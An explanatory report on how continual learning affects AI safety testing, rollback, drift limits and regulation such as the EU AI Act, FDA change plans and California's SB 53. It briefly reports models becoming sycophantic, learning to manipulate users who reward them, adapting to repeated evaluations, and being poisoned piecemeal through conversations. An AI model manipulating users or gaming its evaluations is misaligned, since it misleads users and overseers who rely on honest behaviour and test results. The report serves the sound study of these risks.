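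Developers can also lose the benefit of leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data. A model that keeps learning may absorb that material later, and an attacker could supply it in small pieces over many conversations. The pieces would be harder to detect than a whole file of training examples submitted at once. Filtering is easier when an agent stores what it learns as text, because the filter can check both what the agent saw and what it saved.

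### Rollback, repeatable research and responsibility

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. A company that updates its model continuously can save checkpoints too, but it has to work out which one to restore. If one bad update caused the problem, testers could search 100 checkpoints in about seven tests by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. But if the behaviour worsened a little with each update, no checkpoint is clearly the last good one.

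Researchers need stable versions to check each other's work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scores on reasoning tests already depend on prompt formatting and software settings. If the weights also change between two teams' experiments, the second team can't easily tell whether the first made a mistake. Named versions also helped Qiu and colleagues, who could look for sudden changes in what ChatGPT users discussed only because they knew when one version had replaced another.

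After an accident, investigators can put the same request to a frozen model and see what it does. With a continuously updated model, they need the weights from the time of the accident. Even then, the cause could be the original training, later learning, or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that liability rules tend to assume somebody made a decision, but there may not have been one.

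A release also gives the public an occasion to object. It has a date, a name and usually a document describing the tests, so journalists and users can compare one version with another. People probably noticed the GPT-4o change partly because it was abrupt. If the same change had been spread over 100 updates, there would have been no clear before and after. Companies already sometimes change a model without changing its name, and continuous updating would make that normal.

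### What could do these jobs instead

Researchers have proposed several substitutes, and have tested some much more than others.

| Substitute | What it does | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Compares each update with a reference version before users get it | Simulations of medical software and robots; Cursor uses one for Composer |
| Drift limit | Triggers new tests, or stops updates, when a model has changed too much | Ways of measuring drift, tried on small models |
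| Separate stable and adaptable parts | Keeps new learning away from safety behaviour | Two small language models, over three to five updates |
| Update log | Records each change and the reason for it | A system that edits safety rules outside the model |
| Regular character training | Retrains the model on its intended behaviour | A related repair step, on small models |
| Monitoring of internal features | Checks whether the mechanism behind a behaviour is still there | Proposed for models that keep learning |
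| Public snapshots | Freezes and tests copies of a model that keeps learning in private | Proposed, though each copy would be an ordinary release |

### Why a gate needs a fixed reference

A release gate is a test that an update must pass before users get it. The result depends on what the developer compares the update with. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes a common arrangement in which each accepted version can serve as the reference for the next evaluation.

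Suppose such a gate accepts any update that keeps at least 99.5% of the previous version's safety score. If every update loses the full 0.5%, the share left after 100 updates is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606.

The model has lost 39% of its original score, although every update passed. At one update every five hours, the loss would take about three weeks. A gate that allowed a total loss of 2% from a fixed anchor would accept the first four updates and reject the fifth, which would bring the loss to 2.5%.

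A developer might allow such small losses because they are hard to measure. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, a 0.5% relative loss lowers that rate to about 94.5%. Reliably detecting the difference takes roughly 30,000 independent answers from each version. After 20 such updates, the rate is about 86%, and a few hundred answers would be enough to distinguish it from the original 95%. Comparing with an older version therefore makes gradual decline easier to detect with fewer answers.

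Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, the standard can sink over time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

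In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching places at each update. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 approved updates would lower each by 12.5. Both measures deteriorated under a gate that compared updates only with the latest approved version, but gates that compared them with every version approved so far limited the decline.

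Comparing updates only with the original version had a different fault, because an update could erase all the recent gains and still seem acceptable. In another simulation, where updates brought improvement for 15 rounds and then alternating periods of decline and improvement, the gate performed about as badly as approving everything. Comparing with the original protects the starting standard, but a developer who wants to keep later improvements also needs to compare with newer versions.

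Stricter comparison lowered average performance in that second simulation. The gate that compared updates only with the latest version did best, because it approved good updates more readily. Feng and colleagues also assumed that the patients and the data stayed much the same. They warn that errors become extremely difficult to control if the ranking of versions keeps changing. This is a serious limitation for a general assistant, since people may change their minds about what a good answer is.

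### How well gates catch bad updates

The most complete test of a gate used a simulated robot arm. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 good updates and 24 faulty ones for the arm's skills of grasping, aligning and placing objects. Some of the faulty updates requested more permissions than the old version had, and others made the arm behave more aggressively or removed its ability to stop safely.

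The first checks accepted all the good updates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The other six had faults just below the thresholds. Updates that passed then ran in a sandbox, and after that in shadow mode, where the new version receives live input while the old one stays in control. Of the problems found in these two stages, 40% appeared only in shadow mode. For instance, some updates kept retrying failed actions, which the sandbox never revealed because the fault depended on live timing. A developer who tests only in a laboratory could miss the same kind of fault in a coding agent.

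After six rounds, the arm completed 65.5% of its tasks with no updates, 72.9% when it accepted every update, and 67.4% with the gate. On these averages, the gate kept only about a quarter of the benefit of updating (1.9 of 7.4 points), though Qin and colleagues say it kept most of it. The results varied so much that the difference between using the gate and accepting every update could be chance. The safety benefit was clearer. By the final round, unsafe updates were going into service in 60% of the runs without the gate and in none of the runs with it.

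Rollback succeeded only about 80% of the time when the researchers disturbed the arm's sensors or movements after an update. Even in a simulation, restoring a version does not guarantee recovery from its mistakes. The study tested replaceable software modules using faults the researchers had designed, but updates to a language model's shared weights can cause faults that nobody thought to check for.

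Other tests are narrower. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a gate and a repair process on a safety classifier, a program that labels content as safe or unsafe, but only with simulated drift. When the classifier missed unsafe content, it often gave the "safe" label with high confidence, so low confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a system in which all learning happens in a working copy, and users get the changes only after the copy passes a test on data kept out of training. The design is sensible, but the models are only kilobytes in size, so retraining them on everything they have learnt takes little compute.

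Frequent testing can also make tests less reliable. Chan warns that a model evaluated repeatedly may adapt to the evaluation, particularly if the results feed back into its training. The developer can overfit too, by choosing whichever checkpoints happen to score well. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends judging an update by different scores from those used to select it, and testing it in the configuration users will get, including its memory and tools. That means keeping some tests secret and replacing them as they become less reliable. Qi, Li and colleagues accept in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that safeguards which prevent catastrophic failures may also make a system less useful or more expensive.

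### Limiting how far a model can drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically re-evaluating any model that exceeds its drift limit. The developer first has to choose what to measure.

*RADE* (2026) proposes counting changed decisions. If g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answer it, decline it or pass it to a person, then the drift between two consecutive versions is

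D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the share of requests for which the two versions decide differently. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that somebody should inspect. It also misses changes within a category. An assistant that begins to flatter people still counts as answering them.

As with a gate, the developer should also compare the current version with the one that testers evaluated, because small changes add up. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of an existing large model, similarly notes that evaluators can identify forgetting only by comparison with a baseline.

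Some apparent drift is noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much variation to expect without drift. The researchers tested two small open models, measuring whether each one complied with harmful requests, accepted human oversight and passed up chances to expand its own role. The model must stay unchanged while it produces both samples, so the developer of a system that keeps learning would still have to save frozen copies.

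A limit on drift gives false reassurance if it is measured on the wrong prompts. Bach and colleagues found that penalising a model for changing its answers to harmless prompts did little to keep it refusing dangerous ones. The developer has to measure drift on the dangerous requests, and on anything else that should stay the same.

When the right answers change over time, developers can instead test for consistency. Chan gives the example of a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For a chatbot, testers could check that it responds to the same request in the same way whatever political views the user mentions. These tests don't need an up-to-date answer key, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass them.

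### Protecting the weights behind safe behaviour

Fast updates would be much less worrying if a developer could keep safe behaviour in a stable part of the model and confine everyday learning to another. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate the two mathematically within one network.

The method first uses 500 safety examples to find the directions of weight change that most affect safe answers. During later training, it removes most of the part of each update that points in those directions. If an update were (3, 4) and the first coordinate were fully protected, the model would receive (0, 4). Each round of training is followed by a test of refusals on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, the model is briefly retrained on safety examples.

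The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on five subjects in turn. The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, and higher is better.

| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
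| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor prevented most of the damage, but training steps took about 18% longer, and after three subjects the model scored slightly lower on its new tasks (61.4, compared with 62.7 after ordinary fine-tuning). Mixing in safety examples gave weaker results, so the success of replay in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, which tested only one round of later training, may not hold over several rounds.

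Even so, the protected model lost about two points with every update. The overall loss was nearly 11%, although the threshold for repairs was 5%, probably because the monitor counted only refusals while the score also covered truthfulness and bias. SafeAnchor also penalizes changes to the answers to safety questions, but it compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up, as they can with a moving gate. Guo and colleagues stopped after five updates, which is about a day's worth at Composer's pace.

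*In-Cell Learning* describes another approach, in which a model updates its weights without changing the file the developer released. Other software could then avoid adapting to a new file. But leaving the file unchanged doesn't by itself keep the old test results valid, because testers examined the model before it learnt anything more.

### Logs, retraining and internal monitoring

An update log would mainly help investigators. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that keeps a readable log, leaves the language model unchanged and updates two files outside it, a list of safety rules and a safety prompt. Each update makes one change of a permitted type, such as adding a pattern to block, and the log records the reason, the evidence and the test scores. If an update fails its tests, the system restores the old files exactly.

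A log of changes to weights would be much less informative. Each cycle of Composer's training uses billions of tokens, and a record of them all would not show which ones made the model more agreeable. It would also contain people's private work. Investigators could retrain an old checkpoint without some of the data and compare the results, but each test would take a lot of computing power. A log also can't help prevent harm unless someone reads it in time.

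Regular retraining could restore some of the last-mover advantage. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a developer giving a model a small amount of character training every day before returning it to service. Safety training would then come last again, until the model learned from its next conversation. The nearest evidence comes from the repair step in *SafeAnchor*. Retraining for 100 steps recovered 1.9 points of safety, and 200 steps recovered 2.7. Going to 400 steps added only another 0.2 and somewhat reduced the model's ability at the new task.

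That is encouraging for small losses. However, Shao and colleagues found that further safety training hardly helped one of their self-trained models, and Chan considers the reinforcement learning behind today's aligned models too expensive to repeat constantly. Daily training can also teach only the character its designers thought to describe. If it uses the same few examples each day, the model may learn to handle those while its behavior keeps drifting in other situations.

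The remaining technical idea is to monitor the model's internals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test, and internal monitoring to checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, software could check them after every update, which would be faster than trying thousands of prompts. These checks might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

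The Oxford group says the necessary tools don't exist yet. Current methods describe the features of a fixed model, but there is no mature way to track those features through a million updates. A feature could survive but stop controlling the model's refusals. Chan is more hopeful about probes, small programs that classify a model's internal signals while it runs. In fixed models, they work about as well as using another language model to check the text, with a fraction of the computation. But as of her February 2026 talk, researchers had not applied them to models that keep learning, and she doubted that they would be enough.

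### Snapshots of a private learner

A company could also let a model learn continuously in private and publish frozen copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this plausible for the most powerful systems. The company would release a new copy as often as it could test one, and let only trusted partners use the version that keeps learning.

For the public, this preserves nearly everything that fixed releases provide, though the assistant is always somewhat out of date. It doesn't help the people who work with the private version. That model might write the company's code or help train its successor, and a report on last month's snapshot would not describe it. The essay also notes that the arrangement could break down if competitors released continuous learners, or if regulators objected to a large gap between the models companies use and the ones they sell.

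### The argument that frozen models are not safer

All these substitutes assume that a frozen model is the safe starting point. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) dispute this in *Position*, a paper from a leading machine learning conference. They argue that the world keeps changing after a model stops learning. People adapt to the model, conditions shift, the developer's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. A fixed model therefore either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both bring risks.

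Their simplest example is a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller trained once and then frozen fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also describe a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021, which matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results. It brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year and shortened passengers' waits. Before relying on it everywhere, Lyft tested it by switching back and forth between matching methods and comparing the outcomes.

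A similar argument applies to chatbots. Attackers keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, and a frozen model remains vulnerable to tricks that are already widely known. A coding assistant may keep recommending a library after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it. In such cases, waiting months for the next release is itself unsafe. But a model's refusal to help with a weapon doesn't deteriorate the way a pendulum's parts do. And while a pendulum's controller can measure directly whether it is succeeding, user approval doesn't measure whether a refusal was right.

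In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano assumes that no small number of decisions matters much, in order to isolate one part of the alignment problem. Under that assumption, a developer can keep training the model on whatever situations come up. The model may behave badly for a while when something new happens, but it will adapt, and the total harm from its mistakes stays small. Christiano wasn't recommending that companies update their products continuously.

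He states the goal as a bound. Over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with an aligned model should be at most of the order of

ρk√T.

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the model can learn from a decision's outcome. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of ρk/√T per decision. Ignoring constants, with ρ = 1 and k = 10, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million.

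This is a reason to update quickly. If a company retrains every five hours instead of every three months, k falls by a factor of more than 400, and the bound falls with it. Nobody has proved that the bound holds for large neural networks, because the standard proof needs a simpler kind of loss function, but Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice.

### Irreversible harm and bad feedback

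The argument stops working when one decision can do great damage. If ρ is a million instead of 1, the bound is a million times larger and guarantees very little. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples from ordinary software. In 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Retraining every five hours would not have prevented Knight Capital's loss, which took less time than one cycle.

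A supporter of continuous updating can reply that neither case involved a system that learns. Both are warnings about sending out any update without enough checks, and a large numbered release can fail in the same way. Smaller updates might even be safer, since each changes less. But if 400 small updates replace one release, the total risk falls only if each carries less than a four-hundredth of the release's risk.

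Christiano's argument also depends on a good measure of what each decision is worth, and he regards finding one as the main difficulty. Behdin and colleagues similarly limit their case to systems whose feedback developers can trust. But their examples of reliable feedback are clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions, which reliably record what people did, even when it was not good for them. Training faster on such signals can therefore produce the wrong behaviour sooner. Meta's chatbot earned more hearts while becoming less helpful, and in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learnt to manipulate the few users who rewarded them for it.

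The reply to this is that freezing a model doesn't improve the feedback. The sycophantic GPT-4o was a fixed release, trained partly on users' ratings. Continuous training would at least let a developer correct a fault on the day someone found it, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that this could work better than the usual remedy today, rewriting the system prompt. The essay adds that methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well. Correcting faults quickly also helps only once somebody has noticed them. Christiano himself warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can get worse through many tiny steps that people don't understand.

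A natural compromise would be to let a model learn more slowly about dangerous subjects than about harmless ones. In a model with shared weights, this depends on keeping the two kinds of learning separate, but the protected model in *SafeAnchor* still lost some safety with every harmless subject it was trained on. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to monitor a continual learner in use and to keep a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. The obvious candidate is an earlier version that has been frozen and tested.

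## How laws written for fixed products treat systems that keep learning

Fixed versions suit the way governments regulate products. A manufacturer shows that a product is safe before selling it, and again after any large enough change. A model that learns from use may change so gradually that no single change is large enough to require another safety review.

A hypothetical example helps compare when different laws would require a new review. A developer updates an assistant every five hours, or 4.8 times a day. The assistant refuses 95% of dangerous requests at first, and each update lowers that rate by 0.02 percentage points. The rate falls to about 92% after a month and 77.5% after six months.

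### When a changed system counts as new

The European Union's AI Act places many of its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for loans. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets requirements such as those for accuracy and human oversight. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" legally counts as new, and the provider must assess it again.

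Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies this test to a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer adds video analysis and starts using the tool to assess its own staff for promotion, the modification is probably substantial. If it only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, it is less clear whether the modification is substantial, although accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups.

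An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and left the Act's provisions on learning systems unchanged.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recital in the original Act equates a significant design change with a substantial modification. But whether a modification is substantial depends on what was foreseen in the first assessment, and these systems will never have had that assessment, so it is unclear when gradual learning would end their exemption.

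### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time.

How much the exception allows depends on how precisely a provider has to predict what its system will learn. A statement as broad as "the assistant will adapt to feedback" could excuse almost any change. CERRE argues for a narrower reading, in which changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

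Suppose the developer sells the assistant to employers for screening job applicants, and the dangerous requests are attempts to filter people by ethnicity or age. If the documentation sets a minimum refusal rate of 90%, the assistant's rate falls to that minimum after 250 updates, or 52 days, and any further fall would require a new assessment. With a minimum of 75%, the same assistant could continue for about 208 days before reaching that point.

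Providers therefore have a reason to define the permitted changes broadly, although they must show that the whole range meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and most other listed uses, they carry out the assessment themselves, so a new assessment would not necessarily involve anyone from outside the company.

### Feedback loops and live tests

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a high-risk system that keeps learning produces biased results that affect its later input. Developers must design the system to prevent such loops or, if they can't, to keep the risk as low as possible. A hiring tool could create one by learning only from the performance of people it had recommended. With no performance data on the applicants it rejected, it couldn't learn that some of them would have done well.

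*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Perdomo and colleagues analysed the same effect in their work on performative prediction. The law calls for mitigation but sets no numerical limit, so it does not specify when the screening assistant would need a new review.

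Article 15 also covers data poisoning, which would include a campaign of false ratings meant to weaken refusals. It less clearly covers sincere ratings from users who dislike refusals. The Act relies on monitoring after release to catch risks that emerge as a system learns, so the developer would have to keep measuring refusals even if no update required a new assessment.

Live training also makes it hard to separate testing a model from releasing it. Cursor finds out how well a checkpoint works by giving it to customers. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It separately allows such tests for high-risk systems before release, and requires a written plan, registration and informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, and points out that regulators could treat an A/B test in an existing product either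 as research or as deployment of a modified system.

### Assistants without a first assessment

Most chatbots have no baseline conformity assessment, because their developers don't sell them for a high-risk purpose. A company that turns one into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

The chatbot's developer may find them harder to avoid. According to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a developer that presents its product as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing promotes those uses.

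Providers of general-purpose models also have separate duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. By that reasoning, the assistant would remain one model through 1,752 updates in a year, even if it changed greatly. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied ways to measure behavioural change that could help regulators decide when a modified model counts as a distinct one.

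The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with updates more directly. Developers who sign it and make the most advanced models give the regulator a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, such as further training that changes the model's capabilities. For their most capable models, they must also revise it at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a deliberate change makes a revision necessary, they must finish the new risk assessment before users receive the change.

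No single update to the assistant would meet that test, but the accumulated decline could. The date would depend on how the report described refusals. If the report relied on a refusal rate of at least 90%, the developer should act within 52 days. If it described refusals only in general terms, the developer might not examine the decline until the six-month revision, when the rate would be 77.5%.

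### Change plans for American medical devices

Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act and Europe's medical-device rules apply together to devices that keep learning. American law has a more detailed procedure. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts under the agency's 2024 guidance:

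- A description of the planned modifications, including whether software will make them automatically and whether every device will receive the same ones.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with criteria that the update must meet.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, both individually and together.

Suppose a medical version of the assistant reads scans and declines to interpret blurred ones. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the assistant still declines at least 90% of blurred scans. If the rate falls as in the main example, the plan covers the first 250 updates. The manufacturer would have to fix the next update or seek FDA authorisation for a change outside the plan.

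Congress also added a protection against the kind of gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, at least when a new device enters the market. Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the applicant must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

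These plans mostly suit scheduled updates. A 2019 FDA discussion paper described the AI devices authorised up to then as typically "locked", meaning they did not change with use. Caption Guidance, ultrasound software authorised in 2020, was an early device with a change plan, which covered future modifications. The guidance allows automatic updates in principle, but specifying and testing a change to a scan reader is much easier than listing everything that millions of users might teach a general assistant.

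### State laws on modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model just below the threshold could cross it while learning from users. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

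The law sets no numerical threshold for that phrase. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modified model needs a new report. The assistant's developer would therefore choose its own trigger. If it chose a fall of two percentage points since the last report, it would have to file a new one at the 100th update, after about 21 days. If it compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, the decline would never require a report.

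California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Precise commitments are easier to enforce than vague ones, so companies have a reason to be vague. They must review their frameworks every year, but by then the assistant would refuse only about 60% of dangerous requests.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would not expose the assistant's falling refusal rate any sooner, because neither law treats such a decline in itself as a reportable incident.

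### Thirty days before which release?

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October). For a numbered model, the start of that period is fairly clear. It is less clear for the assistant, which gets a new checkpoint every five hours, or 144 in 30 days.

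If only the first launch counts as a release, the government examines the assistant once, and its later learning falls outside the framework. If every checkpoint counts and the developer provides the full 30 days, users always receive a model that is a month old. Live training of the kind Cursor uses would then slow to about 12 rounds a year instead of 1,752, because each update needs data from people using the latest checkpoint.

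A workable AI testing framework would need some threshold for change, such as a new ability or a certain distance from the last checkpoint the government examined. In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Regulating models or whole systems

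Even a good threshold can miss a harmful change in behavior if it applies only to a model's weights. The coding agent tested by Shao and colleagues refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from ordinary work, although its weights stayed the same. The EU's definition of substantial modification, however, refers to a change to the AI system, which leaves room to include changes to its memory, tools and instructions.

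*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer can increase what a model can do without changing the model itself, by giving it more computing time for each answer, better software and tools, or access to restricted data. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model matched much stronger reasoning models when it generated and combined many attempts at an answer. Rules that focus on models assume that training largely determines what a model can do.

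The paper predicts that continual learning will weaken such rules further, because poisoned data or accidental loss of safety training could make a safe model unsafe. It recommends monitoring after release and more attention to the organisations that build and run AI systems. Under its proposals, companies that greatly extend a model's abilities would also be partly responsible for testing the result. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from sharing that responsibility with its customers. Still, a customer that adds tools and memory to an assistant often knows more than the original developer about how people use it.

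A change in one system can also make another less safe. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes the distribution of its scores. The alarm program was validated on the old distribution, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Reviewing each product separately could miss this.

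One objection is that the model still limits what any system built on it can do, and many of the most impressive systems used leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary. They also acknowledge that there are too many different systems to supervise all of them closely, and that rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking. They propose starting to prepare other forms of oversight before rules for models have clearly failed.

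### The cost of repeated review

Reviewing systems more often would burden developers and regulators. CERRE warns that if regulators treat too many changes as substantial, companies may avoid improving their products. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because technical standards and national arrangements for the first assessments were late, so authorities would struggle to reassess a system every five hours.

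The cost depends heavily on what triggers a review. The table applies four possible triggers to the assistant, assuming the developer restores the refusal rate to 95% after each review.

| What triggers a review | Reviews in a year | Refusal rate at the first review |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 1,752 | 94.98% |
| A fall of 1 point since the previous update | 0 | – |
| A fall of 2 points since the last reviewed version | 17 | 93% |
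| Six months since the last review | 2 | 77.5% |

CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, while leaving routine updates alone. A limit on total change would trigger a review sooner in this example, but a periodic review could also find problems that nobody had thought to measure. Using both need not be very expensive, because software could run the test for total change often, and people would carry out a full review only when the test failed or the scheduled date arrived. About 2,200 test answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 93%.

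EU product guidance lets companies keep old test results for anything a modification does not affect. It is easy to work out what a new motor affects in a machine, but hard to work out what further training affects in a language model, because training on one subject can change behaviour in another. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, maths training affected refusals, so a developer who assumed it couldn't would have skipped the most important test.

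The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour in real time and each test report states how long its results should remain valid. Auditors would need continuing access to the system's current weights, training data and update process. The EU's July amendments move a little in that direction. They allow the Commission's AI Office to order access to many assistants whose developer also built the underlying model, and to require the company to keep records needed to check compliance. The office could use that power to make a company preserve old checkpoints and compare the assistant with them.

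## Whether continuous updating will end numbered releases

Regulators may be able to make a company keep its old checkpoints, but the company still decides how long each one stays in service. It could keep shortening that time, or leave the weights unchanged and have the assistant learn by writing notes. The table lists four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What changes between releases | Does a version number still identify the weights? | Closest example in 2026 |
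|---|---|---|---|
| Public models that change continuously | The weights everyone uses | No | Recommenders such as Sona |
| Fixed weights with growing memory | Notes and other records | Yes, but the notes also affect behaviour | ChatGPT and Claude Code |
| Ever more frequent releases | Nothing, but each release is soon replaced | Yes, if every checkpoint gets its own name | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, a week apart |
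| Continual learners inside companies, with public snapshots | The weights of the private model | Yes, for the public copies | None confirmed |

A company can combine these. OpenAI already gives ChatGPT a memory and replaces the model behind it every few weeks or months.

### Learning as part of the job

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained only on human text and human judgements can't go far beyond what people already know. They want agents to keep learning from the results of their own actions throughout months or years of use. A health assistant, for example, could track someone's sleep and heart rate and use those measurements as its reward, instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. The user's feedback would adjust how much each measurement counts.

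They think such agents could be safer in some ways. Like Behdin and colleagues, they point out that a fixed system can't adapt when the world changes. A learning agent could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. They concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Their design also relies on user satisfaction to correct the reward, and Williams and colleagues showed in experiments that models can learn to manipulate that signal.

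Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger for learning from experience than for changing a model's weights after release. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. A company can run that kind of practice before release and then freeze the model. Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including within its context, so an agent with fixed weights and very good notes could count as learning from experience.

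Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first round, according to *Learning from experience* (2026). Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said people don't arrive at a job knowing how to do it, so a superintelligent system needn't either. He imagined releasing an unfinished system, something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", that would be a very quick student and learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error at work. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn every job in the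 economy at once and merge what they had learnt, which people cannot do.

Sutskever did not explain how the system would learn or whether its weights would change. According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified three days later that today's methods would keep producing better models, but that "something important" would still be missing. His forecast therefore allows for many more numbered releases before a system like his student appears.

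### Are the methods nearly ready?

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written no later than January 2026, Samuel Knoche thinks that weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume. He bases this mainly on Titans and Hope, two designs from Google researchers.

Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, the memory network predicts what goes with each new piece of text. A large error means the text was surprising, and the network adjusts its weights slightly to store the new association. It also gradually weakens old associations. The rest of the model stays frozen.

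Hope divides more of the model into blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks learn new material quickly, while slow ones change less often and retain earlier learning. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With only its context, it largely lost the ability to translate the first language when it learned the second. With three speeds of memory, it translated the first almost as well as if it had never learned the second.

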